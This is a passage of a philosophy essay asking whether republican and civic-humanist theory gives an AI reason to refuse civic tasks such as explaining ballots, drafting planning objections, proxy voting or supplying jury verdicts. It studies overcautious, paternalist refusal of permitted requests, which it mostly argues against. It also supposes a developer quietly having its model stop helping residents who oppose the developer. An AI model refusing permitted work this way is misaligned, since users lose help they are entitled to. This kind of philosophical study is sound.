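Sparrow's lecture *Slaves to the algorithms?* (2026) is about governments that use AI to make or inform decisions, which is closer to OFFICE. Citizens often can't contest such decisions because they can't find out the reasons for them, which makes the decisions less legitimate and, in republican terms, arbitrary. Relying too much on AI is also likely to weaken the civic virtues that protect liberty, and AI might make a government so powerful that it doesn't need to fear revolution. Sparrow does not reject all use of AI in government, but he wants citizens to be able to contest its decisions publicly. He also wants research into limiting the damage to political culture, and restraint in building systems that would give governments too much power.

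Hamilton reports an argument by Sparks and Jayaram that human officials pose a danger too, because mood, hunger or pride can affect how they use their discretion. A planning officer who dislikes an applicant may find a reason to turn her down. A published algorithm that treats every application alike could remove that power over her. But Sparks and Jayaram add that if a bank uses an algorithm to decide who gets a loan, customers must be able to challenge its decisions, or it may simply carry out the will of the people who designed it.

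That condition separates a public decision to use AI from a councillor's private decision to let a chatbot choose. A legislature could adopt a system openly, publish its rules and set up a tribunal to hear appeals. The councillor's private use of a chatbot has none of these safeguards. The applicant may not know that an AI was involved, and she can't ask it for its reasons. If the councillor defends the result with reasons made up afterwards, the applicant will be contesting reasons that didn't produce the decision.

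### Which refusals does this support?

In ADVICE, where a voter asks an AI to explain a ballot measure, republicans have little reason to want a refusal. The voter still decides how to vote, and good information helps her control the government. Republicans could want the AI to decline to recommend a candidate, because the maker of a very popular model could otherwise sway an election. That reason would weaken if voters could choose among many independent advisers with openly different leanings, as they can among newspapers that endorse candidates.

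In VOICE, where an AI writes a resident's planning comment, refusing may do harm. Objecting to a planning application is a form of contestation, and a resident who writes poorly needs it as much as anyone. The main republican reason to hold back is that hundreds of padded submissions could stop officials from giving anybody a proper hearing, as they nearly did in Põhja-Pärnumaa. A short letter that states her real objection avoids this problem, so the AI should write one.

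An AI has a good republican reason to refuse PROXY if one company could secretly alter a large number of votes, if the twin would vote on resemblance alone, or if the citizen could not realistically take the task back. The AI could still offer to remind her of the election and prepare a draft ballot for her to approve. It no longer has this reason to refuse if she can give binding instructions and see each vote in time to change it, if outsiders can inspect the system and block updates, and if no supplier handles more than a small share of the electorate. A proxy might then even reduce domination. Officials find it easier to put every prison in a district whose residents never vote, and proxies could give those residents some protection.

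The case for refusing is strongest in OFFICE, because the juror or councillor holds power over somebody else and has no authority to pass it on. An AI can explain terms or organise the evidence where the rules permit, but it should not supply the verdict. This reason would also lapse, though only if the law changed to give the person affected a way to challenge the AI's decision before somebody able to overturn it. The office-holder's consent is not enough, however good the AI is.

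A developer's ability to make its model refuse is also a form of power. If most people relied on a single model, its developer could decide which civic tasks it helped with, and might quietly stop helping residents who object to the developer's data centres. An open refusal does little harm to a user who can easily go elsewhere. If she can't, a republican should want public rules about what the model may decline, and an independent body that can hear complaints and overrule the company.

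## Does the intrinsic good of self-government give an AI reason to refuse?

Suppose a company builds an AI proxy that votes for its owner and has none of the faults that worry instrumental republicans. She can correct it at any time, outsiders inspect it, and it always votes as she would have voted if she had studied the question and discussed it with her neighbours. Pettit would have little to object to. Civic humanists would still object, because she hasn't studied the question or discussed it herself.

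Civic humanists argue that judging public questions with other people, and acting on that judgement, is good for the person who does it. She can have this good only by doing these things herself, so a delegate that judges and acts for her gives her the result without the good, however faithful it is. A wise brother who filled in her ballot would take away just as much as a machine would. The argument doesn't depend on today's error rates either. Better AI would improve the result, but she still wouldn't be judging or acting herself, and a proxy that never made mistakes would give her even less reason to look into a question.

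A citizen who has an AI proxy vote for her can still take part in self-government. Appointing the proxy is itself a political choice, and if she spends an hour a week arguing with it and changing its instructions, she is plainly judging public questions. How much of the good of self-government she loses depends on how much of the judging she leaves to the proxy, and hardly at all on whose software submits her ballot.

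### Where help turns into substitution

In ADVICE, a voter asks an AI to explain a ballot measure, and the AI can give her more to think about. Arendt held that a citizen judges better the more positions of absent people she can call to mind. An AI can tell a childless voter how a school tax might look to a teacher or to a pensioner on a fixed income, and the voter then has to weigh these positions. If it tells her to vote yes and she obeys, the AI has weighed them for her.

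A civic humanist would therefore be wary of recommendations even if voters could choose among many rival advisers, though that choice would largely satisfy an instrumental republican. But people who judge together also tell each other what they think, and a voter who argues with a recommendation may think harder than one who reads a neutral summary.

In VOICE, where an AI writes a planning comment, two residents could submit the same letter and have done very different things. One told the AI what she had seen on the street when school finished, rejected its first draft, and cut a claim about house prices that she didn't believe. The other typed "object to the flats" and signed the result. The first resident has spoken with help, as George Washington did in his Farewell Address. Alexander Hamilton wrote most of the prose, but Washington had decided what he wanted to tell the country, and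 publishing it was his own act. The second resident may have left the thinking to the AI, or she may have thought about the flats for months and dislike typing, and the AI can't tell which from her four-word request.

The loss looks greatest in PROXY, where the AI takes over both the judging and the voting, but it depends on the kind of vote. Arendt complains in *On Revolution* that a voter in modern party politics can only accept or reject a choice that others have made. Someone who delegates such a vote gives up little of what Arendt means by action. Delegating a vote on whether to close the town library gives up more, because the voters decide the matter themselves and can argue about it beforehand. Delegation could also free time for such arguments. A woman who lets a proxy choose the sewer board and spends the evening at the library hearing takes part more than she did before. The good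 of self-government doesn't require her to perform every civic task herself.

In OFFICE, a juror who lets an AI decide misses the experience of judging, but other people lose more. The other jurors get a colleague who can announce a conclusion but can't defend it or change her mind. The defendant also loses something, even if the verdict is correct.

### Three recent arguments about AI

The philosopher John Tasioulas describes the defendant's loss in *The classical key to the AI revolution* (Engelsberg Ideas, 2025). He writes about judges, but much of what he says fits jurors. We want a judge to decide for reasons that justify the decision, to answer for it personally, and to be able to feel for the defendant. An AI might pass the same merciful sentence, but the mercy wouldn't express anyone's sympathy. He says a system called Lex Machina predicts the outcome of American patent cases as accurately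 as a top lawyer, but it does this partly from the names of the judge and the lawyers and the amount of money involved, which are bad reasons for deciding a case.

Tasioulas also gives three arguments against a system that would collect everyone's preferences and choose the most popular option. The first is that democracy should combine people's considered judgements about the common good, which may differ from their preferences. The second is that those judgements should come out of informed debate among equals. The third is that citizens should make the decision themselves, so that they are accountable for it. Better AI could partly meet the first objection by asking people what they think is best for the town instead of what they want. It could not meet the other two, because even if it correctly predicted how a debate would end, citizens would not have held the debate or made the decision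 themselves.

Tasioulas draws on Aristotle's idea that a good life consists in exercising distinctively human capacities, and he thinks people do this in democratic politics. He also values democracy for its results, such as peace and widely shared prosperity, so his case is only partly civic humanist. He claims that language models lack genuine understanding, but the case against delegation is stronger without this disputed claim, because even a proxy that understood politics perfectly would leave its owner with nothing to do. He welcomes AI that draws people into politics, for instance by tailoring explanations of an issue to each citizen or by moderating discussions among those most affected.

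The Cosmos Institute, which trains technologists in philosophy, is more concerned in *Politics Cannot be Simulated* with what civic life does to people over time. It distinguishes aggregation, which turns citizens' preferences into decisions, from formation, which makes people into better citizens, and thinks most projects on AI and democracy serve aggregation. *Habermolt* aims to make participation possible on an unprecedented scale, but on this view its agents multiply opinions without giving anyone practice in governing. The institute thinks people become citizens by being responsible for the consequences of a decision alongside others who must live with it too, and that no AI system can provide this experience.

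Its main example is Athens, where citizens drawn by lot spent a year on the council that prepared the assembly's business. A few professional administrators would have worked faster, but the institute thinks the Athenians accepted the delay because they wanted to produce citizens. Drawing lots also made it harder for a faction to capture the council, so Pettit could use the same example. Practice in governing did not always make the Athenians wise. They voted to kill the people of Mytilene, but changed their minds the next day after a second debate.

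The Cosmos Institute accepts tools that make it easier to start taking part in civic life. An AI that puts a planning document into plain words may help a resident join in an activity that forms character, even though the AI's help doesn't do so by itself.

Pressly (2026), in the unpublished draft *Talk to a Human . . . Speak to a Human*, objects to AI even as a discussion partner for a citizen who does her own talking. He imagines Citibot, a free and publicly owned chatbot that deliberates at least as well as a person. He argues that it still couldn't be her partner in the way another citizen can, because two citizens might have been born in each other's place and both must obey the laws they argue about. Citizens also can't close each other like an app, so they have to keep sharing the bus even with people they find unbearable.

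This explains why Citibot can't replace her neighbours, but she might still learn from practising on it, as she might from arguing with a friend abroad. Pressly worries that people who get used to a patient, well-informed machine may come to find human discussion slow, lose the habit of weighing arguments, and become less tolerant of difficult people. He cites an MIT study in which students who wrote essays with a language model became less inclined to question what it produced. But writing an essay is very different from taking part in a town meeting, and much of the rest of his case relies on comparisons with earlier technology. He also acknowledges studies in which AI made people more tolerant of opposing views, though he suspects they were tolerating the AI's wording rather than the people who hold those views. He recommends caution but doesn't propose a ban.

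### When a refusal would help

Tasioulas, the Cosmos Institute and Pressly ask which tools and institutions a democracy should adopt. None of them argues that an AI should refuse a citizen who asks for its help. That claim needs a further argument, because a refusal gives her the good of taking part in self-government only if she then takes part.

Let p be the chance that she votes herself after an AI refuses to be her proxy. Let G be the value to her of taking part, and V the value of a vote that reflects her views. If the proxy is accurate, refusing gains her G when she goes on to vote and costs her V when she doesn't. On average, she is better off only if

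pG > (1 − p)V.

G must be greater than V if half of the people the AI turns away go on to vote, and more than nine times V if only one in ten does. Someone who thinks self-government is among the greatest human goods might accept that, but most people who ask for a proxy probably would not.

Nobody seems to know what p is. It may well be low, because someone who asks for a proxy has shown that she would rather not do the work. A refusal also does nothing for people who, like many in CIP's survey, hold back because they think their view won't change anything.

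A citizen with an AI proxy and a citizen who stays at home both miss the good of taking part, so by the civic humanist's measure neither is worse off than the other. The one who stays at home also loses her say, which is Pettit's concern. A proxy might even be better than staying at home by the civic humanist's measure if it draws its owner into politics. Schneier and Sanders want their proxy to consult the citizen when her view is unclear, and some people might become curious about the questions they are asked.

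### Freedom from politics

Arendt wrote that political life has "never been and will never be the way of life of the many". She wanted small councils that anyone could join, made up of the people who cared enough about public affairs to turn up. Each council would choose deputies from its members to sit on a higher council, and those deputies would do the same. Only people who took part would have a right to be heard, and she accepted that this "would spell the end of general suffrage as we understand it today".

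Everyone else would have excluded themselves, and Arendt counted this "freedom from politics", which she thought Athens and Rome had not known, among the most important negative liberties. A user who tells an AI that politics bores her is exercising this liberty, and on Arendt's view the AI should not push her into public life.

But Arendt gives the user no claim to a proxy either. In her scheme, people who stay away have no voice, and a citizen who uses a proxy wants to have one without turning up. She would object to counting the proxy's vote, which is more a matter for election law than for how a chatbot should behave.

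Irving Louis Horowitz objected that Arendt never explains how her self-chosen guardians would avoid becoming another political party. Pettit would add that the people outside the councils would have no vote to protect themselves. Some of them might care a great deal about politics but be unable to attend because they work nights or have small children. One can reject this part of Arendt's argument and still think that people should be free to ignore politics. In any case, her main complaint was that ordinary citizens had nowhere to act, and an AI wouldn't give them a place to act by refusing to fill in a ballot.

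### Who may form citizens?

Sandel is more willing than Arendt to encourage people to become good citizens, but he gives this task to public institutions and the communities around them. Parents who dislike the civics lessons a school board requires can vote the board out, but users can't vote out the people who train a chatbot. Sandel also liked the variety of institutions that formed citizens in Tocqueville's America. A company whose model refused the same tasks for the same reason everywhere would instead teach millions of people one idea of citizenship.

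The company may still need to consider how its chatbot affects users' civic habits. A chatbot that people consult every day probably shapes their habits even if nobody intends it to, as Sandel thinks workplaces do. Its makers have to choose some design, and they could choose one that leaves the judging to the user. Refusing outright is a stronger form of influence, and Sandel's argument would best support it if citizens had first decided, through their legislature, that everyone must cast their own vote.

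### Does reluctant participation form citizens?

A citizen who fills in a ballot only because an AI wouldn't do it may mark the boxes at random. If she does, she votes without judging anything and gains little that Arendt or Sandel values. But people who start reluctantly can come to care, and the best evidence for this comes from juries, since the law requires people to serve.

Gastil, Deess and Weiser (2002), in *Civic Awakening in the Jury Room*, compared jurors in criminal trials in Thurston County, Washington, who had deliberated and reached a verdict with those who had deadlocked, served as alternates, or gone home when the judge dismissed the trial. Controlling for how often each person had voted before, they found that jurors who reached a verdict were more likely to vote in later elections. NACM, an association of court managers, puts their turnout at 10 percent higher on average.

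The pilot covered only about 800 people in one county, so Gastil, Deess and colleagues (2008), in *Jury Service and Electoral Participation*, matched court and voting records for 13,237 jurors in eight American counties and parishes. Whether a juror deliberates often depends on chance events, such as a last-minute guilty plea. Comparing jurors who deliberated with those who didn't is therefore much fairer than comparing people who volunteer for civic activities with people who don't.

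The larger study, *Deliberative Democracy and the American Civil Jury* (Hans, Gastil and Feller, 2014), reports that jurors who deliberated and reached verdicts increased their voting by 4 percent or more, about as much as people do after a year in student government. The increase appeared only among criminal jurors who had previously voted infrequently. Civil jurors as a whole showed no change.

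When Hans and colleagues reanalyzed the data on civil juries, they found an increase among jurors who had to reach a unanimous decision and among those on juries of twelve. This fits the idea that people gain most when they have to persuade everyone else on the jury. The finding is more tentative than the one about criminal juries because it comes from subgroups within data that had shown no overall effect.

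Hans and colleagues also point out that the records can't show how often the jurors would have voted if the court had never called them. Part of the gap could come from disappointment among people who sat through a trial and then had no say in the outcome. The researchers left out anyone who had always or never voted, because their turnout could move in only one direction. The analysis therefore doesn't show what would get people who never vote to start voting, and a proxy would make the most difference for them.

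Interviews with jurors give some idea of why service might matter to people. Gastil and colleagues interviewed twelve jurors from four trials, and all of them said they would serve again. One, who had helped decide a burglary case, said that people call jury duty a nuisance but that it is good for them to go through it. However, only 40 percent of the jurors invited had volunteered for an interview, and they were probably the more satisfied ones.

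These findings suggest that participation can do good even when it is reluctant, but they give much less support to an AI's refusal. A summons puts a reluctant citizen in a room with other people and gives them a decision that matters, while a user whom an AI refuses to help is still alone with her ballot. The findings apply most directly to OFFICE, because a juror has to keep deliberating if an AI declines to supply a verdict, and deliberating seems to be what makes a difference.

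Raising turnout is also an instrumental benefit. Pettit could welcome jury service because it produces citizens who monitor the government, and he could ask whether some other kind of training would work as well. Civic humanists claim that an afternoon of honest argument in the jury room is worth having even if the juror never votes again, so turnout records can't confirm or refute their view.

### What an AI could do without refusing

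If the good lies in judging, an AI can protect some of it by asking for the citizen's own judgement first. In ADVICE, it could ask what matters most to her about the measure, then give her the best argument against her view. In VOICE, it could ask what she has noticed about the site and whether any version of the plan would satisfy her. Her answers may make the letter more her own, as interviews seemed to do for opinions on Habermolt. The AI could also tell her when the council will hold its hearing, since speaking to her neighbours would give her more of what Arendt and Sandel value than any letter would.

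If someone wants the AI to act as her proxy, it could offer to go through the ballot with her. She might choose three measures to consider carefully and let the AI draft her choices on the rest from what she has told it. She would then be doing some of the judging herself, perhaps for the first time in years.

These questions can become a nuisance. A resident who finds writing difficult, or has ten minutes left of her lunch break, may just want the letter. If she can't skip the questions, the AI is making her pass a test before it will help. One short, optional question seems reasonable, and the AI doesn't need to ask it if she has already explained what she thinks.

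Andrew Sorota asks whether we use AI to replace collective judgement or to give more people a part in it. In *Rescuing Democracy From The Quiet Rule Of AI* (2025), he emphasises that people want others to recognise them as free and equal, and that a decision is still imposed on them even if a machine explains it well. This gives a civic humanist the best reason to want an outright refusal in OFFICE. The juror might be happy to give up her own part, but the defendant is waiting for a decision from people who have listened to him. If the court allows it, an AI could explain the burden of proof to the juror and suggest that she take her doubts back to the other jurors.

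## Is the civic humanist case simply perfectionism about participation?

Most critics who call civic humanism perfectionist mean it as an objection, but the word can refer to three different claims. The first is that taking part in politics makes anyone's life better, even if they would rather not take part. The second is that governments and schools may promote participation for that reason. The third is that an AI may, for the same reason, refuse an adult who asks it to perform a civic task in her place.

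Accepting one of these claims doesn't commit anyone to the others. A taxpayer could believe that reading poetry enriches every life and still think the town should spend nothing on it. Even if the town does buy poetry, its librarian shouldn't refuse to lend a man a thriller on the grounds that Keats would do him more good. A woman might decline to do her friend's French homework because he would be better off learning French, and still not want the government to promote French.

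### What each claim needs

The claim about lives needs an account of why participation is good even for people who don't enjoy it. In a mild version, participation is one good among many, and a life without it can be excellent, as a life without music can. In a strong version, nothing makes up for its absence. According to Szutta's *O cnotach obywatelskich na przykładzie koncepcji instrumentalnego republikanizmu Williama Kymlicki* (2012), the political philosopher Will Kymlicka has the strong version in mind when he criticises "Aristotelian republicanism". Kymlicka takes his description of it from Adrian Oldfield, who defends such a view and holds that people who stay out of politics are radically incomplete and stunted.

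The claim about institutions requires more than a true account of the good life. *Republicanism and Perfectionism*, a draft paper by Lovett and Whitfield (2013), lists three conditions. Officials must be able to judge soundly which ways of life are better, their policies must be able to move people towards those ways of life, and the attempt must not violate any moral constraint. Lovett and Whitfield expect little difficulty with the second condition, because incentives plainly change what people do.

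They also distinguish how far such a policy might go. Under a strong principle, a town would encourage the one correct way of life and discourage all others. Under a moderate principle, it might pay residents to attend council meetings on the grounds that politics is the best life, but it would discourage only bad ways of life and so leave the gardeners alone. Under a weak principle, it would discourage bad ways of life without ranking the rest.

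An AI's refusal raises difficulties that a subsidy for council meetings doesn't. A town can base the subsidy on what is good for most residents, but an AI that refuses must judge what is good for the person asking, who knows far more about her own life than it does. The refusal must also have some chance of getting her to take part. Finally, a software company lacks the standing that voters give a town council.

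### What Rawls and Kymlicka object to

Rawls gave the charge its best-known form. In *Political Liberalism* (1993), he contrasts civic humanism with classical republicanism, which holds that citizens should take part in politics to protect their liberties. He does not object to classical republicanism, and wrote later that free and equal citizens "cannot afford a general retreat into private life". He rejects civic humanism because it holds that citizens fulfil their nature in political life. He calls such a view a comprehensive doctrine, meaning a set of convictions about how to live that reaches well beyond politics.

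Rawls thinks reasonable people will always disagree about such doctrines, because the evidence is complex, people weigh the same considerations differently, and the concepts are vague. He calls these difficulties the burdens of judgement, and concludes that a state should not base its laws on one side's answer. This is an objection to the claim about institutions. Somebody who accepted the objection could still believe that politics is the best life, as long as she didn't try to write that belief into law.

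Rawls does not think political liberty is only a tool. In *A Theory of Justice* he wrote that the grounds for self-government "are not solely instrumental", because an equal political voice strengthens people's sense of their own worth and enlarges their moral sensibilities. Moen (2023), in *Republicanism as critique of liberalism*, cites this passage against Pettit, who had quoted Rawls as ranking the political liberties below the others. Rawls (1988), in *The Priority of Right and Ideas of the Good*, also calls it a misunderstanding to think that a liberal view of justice can use only instrumental ideas of the good. He objects that civic humanists give political life a privileged place in everybody's good.

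Kymlicka also disputes the claim about the good life. According to Szutta, Kymlicka observes that most people today find the best parts of their lives in family, work, religion and leisure. He thinks this is because private life has become richer, with romantic love, the close family and free time, while politics has become too large in scale, too open to money, too stage-managed and too dependent on experts. If the state promoted civic virtue as part of the good life, it would unfairly favour one view of that life over others.

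A perfectionist says that participation is good for people whatever they prefer, so the fact that most people prefer private life can't refute her. She can reply that they don't know what they are missing. Kymlicka's second explanation, the complaint about money and stage management, even supports her. Sandel separates the doubt that self-government is possible in a large modern society from the doubt that it is desirable, and this complaint, which Arendt made in much the same form, supports only the first. But if private life has become richer, people may have good reasons for preferring it, and the best test is what someone who knows both prefers.

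### A nurse who has thought about it

Suppose a nurse on a children's ward wants PROXY, under which an AI would vote for her on all local ballots. She follows the news, knows what the council does, and once served a term on a school board, which she found worthwhile but rather dull. She now wants to spend her evenings with her family and on a course in intensive care. She has read Arendt and knows what Arendt thinks she would lose. She can correct or dismiss her proxy at any time, outsiders inspect it, and no company handles more than a small share of the vote.

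If an AI should still refuse the nurse, somebody must be worse off when it agrees, perhaps the nurse herself. The AI would then be refusing because politics is good for her despite her own considered view, which is a perfectionist reason. Its motive would also be paternalist, even though an open refusal leaves her free to find another service. Lovett and Whitfield report the philosopher Jonathan Quong's argument that paternalism is wrong because it implies that people will fail to act in their own interests unless somebody intervenes. That is hard to justify implying about the nurse because, unlike a user who had never been to a public meeting, she isn't missing any information that the AI could give her.

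The nurse's neighbours may lose something instead, because with fewer citizens watching the council they may have less protection or have to do her share of the watching. An AI could refuse her on those grounds without taking a view about how she should live, just as a court can summon her for jury duty without taking one. But the AI would have to show that her neighbours really lose something and weigh that against what others gain, including the children on her ward, who also have an interest in how she spends her evenings. Moen quotes Geoffrey Brennan and Loren Lomasky, who ask whether we want surgeons to practise their stitches less so that they can consider foreign policy for an hour or two.

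Many people who object to PROXY will have both kinds of reason. We can separate the two by supposing that the town already has more volunteers than seats at its hearings, and that her neighbours lose nothing by her absence. Anyone who still thinks the AI should refuse her must think so for her sake.

### Arendt and the shared world

One of Arendt's two replies to the charge of perfectionism is that, unlike Aristotle's followers, she doesn't derive the value of politics from human nature.

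But perfectionists don't have to appeal to human nature. Lovett and Whitfield point out that many recent perfectionists are liberals, some of whom think autonomy is the only good the state should promote. Arendt, too, makes claims about what is good for people whether or not they want it. In *The Human Condition* she describes a life without speech and action as "literally dead to the world". In *On Revolution* she writes that Jefferson's plan for small wards assumed that "no one could be called happy without his share in public happiness", and she clearly sympathises with this assumption. Her view is therefore still perfectionist, even though she doesn't base it on human nature.

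How much the nurse loses by Arendt's measure depends on what counts as politics. Szutta thinks Kymlicka and the Aristotelian republicans disagree largely about words, because Kymlicka uses "political" for government and coercion, while they use it more broadly. If arguing with colleagues about how to run a ward counts as political action, the nurse already has much of the good, and an AI would have no reason to press more of it on her. Arendt draws the line more narrowly, so she would have to explain why speaking up before a council reveals who a person is, while doing so before colleagues on a ward reveals it less or not at all.

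Her better reply is that action matters for the shared world as well as for the actor. If everyone withdrew into private life, nobody would have a place to appear before others as an equal, and later generations would inherit none. An AI that refuses the nurse on this ground is acting for the people who share that world with her, so it isn't treating her as a poor judge of her own good.

This reply answers the charge of paternalism but only part of the charge of perfectionism. Her neighbours may need a public place to act in so that they can defend themselves, but that is Pettit's reason. Arendt's reason is largely that people can't be free or happy without such a place, which is again a claim about what makes lives go well, this time the neighbours' lives. Arendt also wanted the world to outlast the people in it, and that concern isn't about anyone's life going better. But it is too general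 to count against a single proxy, because the people who do want to act still have one another.

So Arendt is a fairly demanding perfectionist about lives but a much milder one about institutions. She wanted institutions to give everyone a place to act without pushing anyone to take part. Nothing in her work supports the claim about refusal, since she valued freedom from politics so highly.

### Sandel and the meaning of liberty

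Sandel can reply that his argument is about liberty, not the good life. His strong claim is that sharing in self-government is part of liberty. If so, an AI that refused the nurse would be protecting her liberty, which even liberals think deserves protection.

Isaiah Berlin warned against this kind of move in his lecture "Two Concepts of Liberty". He distinguished negative liberty, which people have when others leave them alone, from positive liberty, which they have when they master themselves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the danger with a gambler who wishes he didn't want to gamble. If freedom is self-mastery, somebody who forces him to stop can claim to have set him free. Berlin thought that even when coercion is for a person's good, that person has still been coerced.

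Sandel doesn't propose to force anyone to vote, and an AI that declines a request is far from coercing anyone. The nurse could still make a version of Berlin's complaint. Nobody controls her or stops her from attending the council. If an AI tells her that she will be unfree unless she votes in person, it is using the vocabulary of freedom to express a view about how she should live.

Sandel's claim is more convincing about communities. A town that takes orders from a distant company is recognisably unfree, even if the orders are good. But the nurse's town governs itself, and she can join in whenever she likes. To count her as unfree, Sandel must say that each citizen has to take part personally, and explain why she should care about this kind of freedom. If he says that others will gain power over her unless she takes part, he is giving Pettit's answer, and her well-designed proxy already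 protects her against that. If he says that people who don't govern themselves with others live less fully, he is using "liberty" as another name for a good that perfectionists want her to have.

Sandel may mind being called a perfectionist less than Arendt would. In his review of Rawls's *Political Liberalism*, which has the same title as the book, Sandel (1994) argues that Rawls's new theory avoids disputes about the nature of the self only by becoming vulnerable on other grounds. One of his criticisms is that nobody can settle what justice requires without some reflection on what makes a life good. If he is right, every state relies on a view of the good life, and a critic can't dismiss civic humanism merely for having one. She would have to show that the view is mistaken, or that civic humanism promotes it in the wrong way.

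Sandel is therefore a perfectionist about both lives and institutions, and more openly than Arendt. Of the principles Lovett and Whitfield distinguish, the moderate one fits him best, since he wants schools, workplaces and towns to draw people into public life but doesn't want other ways of life suppressed. His arguments still don't support the claim about refusal, because they concern what citizens may do together, not what a company's product may do to its users.

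### Does Pettit escape the charge?

Pettit has no reason to refuse the nurse, because her proxy leaves her in control. He is therefore not a perfectionist about participation. Some critics think he still depends on a view of the good life, and others think he avoids one only by giving up what was distinctive about republicanism.

Lovett and Whitfield think that freedom from domination rules out strong perfectionism. A state that discouraged every life except the politically active one would need intrusive powers, which would dominate people. Those who didn't fit in might become outcasts, and so fall under the power of employers or neighbours. But a moderate policy that encourages political lives and tolerates other decent ones need not have either effect, so freedom from domination doesn't rule it out.

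Lovett and Whitfield argue that republicans also cannot exclude moderate perfectionism by appealing to Rawls's burdens of judgement. Republicans usually say that domination matters because nobody can flourish under it, which is already a judgement about the human good. In the draft, Lovett and Whitfield conclude that republicans must either accept that some moderate perfectionism may be compatible with their view or give up their main argument for freedom from domination.

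The second half of that choice seems too severe. A person can be confident that slavery is bad for anyone but unsure whether a life in politics is better than one spent keeping bees. Lovett and Whitfield allow that we might be able to identify a few very bad ways of life and still be unable to rank the rest. That knowledge is enough to support weak perfectionism, which is all Pettit needs.

Even so, Pettit's view can be paternalist in some cases. Suppose the nurse wants a cheaper proxy, understands that she can't correct it and that the company can redirect it at will, and doesn't mind. On Pettit's account she would still be in the company's power, just as a contented slave is still in a master's power. If an AI refused to set up the proxy purely for her sake, it would be putting her protection ahead of her considered wishes. It would usually have a better reason to refuse, because a company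 able to redirect her vote also gains some power over her neighbours.

The philosopher Charles Larmore wrote a critique of Pettit in 2001. The Stanford Encyclopedia cites him among those who warn that if "arbitrary" power meant unjust power, republican freedom would collapse into a general account of the human good. An AI could then declare that any proxy dominates the nurse, because leaving politics is against her true interests. Pettit's definition avoids this by leaving justice out. The encyclopedia also lists Larmore among the critics who think that Pettit's republicanism, read this way, is a form of liberalism.

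Moen has worked out that criticism in detail. For Pettit, a legitimate government promotes the interests that citizens who treat one another as free and equal can avow in public without embarrassment. The main one is being able to use the basic liberties securely. Rawls asks for the same thing in other words. Pettit might still demand more vigilance from citizens than Rawls does, but he wants the state to stay largely neutral between their views of the good life, so he asks them only to be ready to act when "the red lights go on", not to keep watch all the time. Moen concludes in *Eliminating Terms of Confusion* that Rawls and Pettit defend the same institutions on the same grounds.

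Moen thinks republicans can challenge liberalism only if they give up neutrality, and he calls the result comprehensive republicanism. Citizens would have to know in detail how their institutions work and watch officials even when no one has raised an alarm. They would also put pressure on neighbours who didn't do their share, and schools would prepare children for a highly political life. The nurse would do badly by this standard. Moen says that people like her free-ride on others' efforts, but he doesn't say that her life is worse for it. A view can therefore favour political lives over private ones without claiming that they are better for the people who live them.

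This also answers Paul Weithman, who argued in 2004 that republicans who encourage civic virtue must assume that being civic-minded is good in itself for the individual. They need only assume that it protects people. But Moen grants that comprehensive republicanism may be neither workable nor desirable. He offers it as a standard for judging what a society gives up when its citizens are inattentive, and compares their inattention to a disease that is real even if nobody can cure it. Moen's standard gives an AI no reason to refuse the nurse, because a standard that may be wrong to enforce on citizens is a poor basis for turning down their requests.

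Lovett and Whitfield took a position between Pettit's and Moen's in their 2016 article "Republicanism, Perfectionism, and Neutrality". As Moen reports it, they argued that republicans can't be neutral, because protecting people from arbitrary power calls for measures such as compulsory voting, subsidies for running for office, and an education that instils "a patriotic love of republican institutions". They argued that republicans can still be tolerant, encouraging political lives as long as they impose no special disadvantage on any other worthwhile way of life. Moen replies that this limit is liberal, and that it weakens the protection republicans say they want.

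Whether any of these measures breaks neutrality depends on what the state has to be neutral about. In an example from Lovett and Whitfield's draft, rules for the humane slaughter of animals aim only to protect animals, but they may make kosher food more expensive and so make some Jewish ways of life harder. Similarly, compulsory voting suits people who like politics, but a government might adopt it purely to keep officials in check. If neutrality concerns only a policy's aims, Pettit can ask for much more vigilance than Moen allows, and the limit will be the burden it places on people like the nurse.

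If Moen is nevertheless right that Pettit's theory is a kind of liberalism, Pettit can no longer treat liberalism as a rival, but his argument is largely unaffected. He has conceded that there "might be some merit" in the name "liberal republicanism". His reasons for limiting what an AI does with the nurse's ballot would be the same under either name. An AI could, for example, act as her proxy on condition that she reviews its votes every few months. The reviews would take up some of her evenings, but their purpose would be to keep the company under control, and she could do them without ever coming to like politics.

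## Can participation matter for its own sake without being part of the good life?

Suppose the town strikes the nurse off the electoral roll. Her vote has never decided anything, so she loses very little protection. She wasn't going to take part in person, so she also loses little of what Arendt and Sandel value. She would still have good reason to be angry. An obvious explanation is that the town has treated her as less than her neighbours, which doesn't depend on results or on what makes a life go well.

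### Equal standing

Kolodny develops this idea in *The Pecking Order* (2023), which Pettit answers in his September 2026 draft. Kolodny thinks everyone has a claim against being set beneath another person in a social hierarchy. A person can rank below someone else by being in their power, by having less power over third parties, or by getting less respect for no good reason.

Kolodny doesn't object to every inequality of power, and thinks one matters less if it is brief, confined to one setting or easy to escape. A driving examiner's power over a learner lasts forty minutes and is far from caste or bondage, Kolodny's extreme cases. Officials' power over citizens is lasting and very hard to escape, but he thinks officials and citizens can still be equals if officials use that power only for impersonal reasons, live under the same rules and answer to citizens for what they do. Citizens should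 also have equal influence over official decisions, meaning that each has "as much opportunity as any other individual for informed, autonomous influence".

On this view, having an equal say is part of being an equal, and it matters whether or not it leads to better decisions or anyone enjoys politics. The nurse could find every council meeting dull and still insist on staying on the roll.

Pettit replies that the wrong Kolodny identifies is different from domination but no deeper. He argues that a slave's main complaint is about being at the master's mercy, and that ranking below him usually follows from that. Pettit also objects that Kolodny makes subordination depend on people's attitudes. On Kolodny's account, a powerful man subordinates a weaker one only if he uses or welcomes his power, or if the weaker man responds with fear or gratitude. Torvald could then end Nora's subordination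 by being entirely well disposed towards her and regretting the power the law gives him, whereas Pettit thinks the law should take that power away. A wife who kept deferring to her husband would also share the blame for her subordination.

The objection is strong if Pettit reads Kolodny correctly. The nurse has a complaint even if the officials who removed her name are sincerely sorry, so her equal standing should rest on a right to vote and not on the officials' attitudes. Pettit can agree, because he also wants citizens to have equal shares of control. He notes that Kolodny leaves open whether a state could avoid subordinating its citizens without giving them equal influence.

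### Unequal delegates

Kolodny asks for an opportunity to influence decisions, and a citizen who votes through an AI keeps that opportunity as long as she can go back to voting herself. Her neighbours don't outrank her just because software marked her ballot. The AI and the company that provides it can't outrank her either, since Kolodny thinks only natural persons can outrank each other. But the executives who can alter the AI are natural persons, so she could rank below them.

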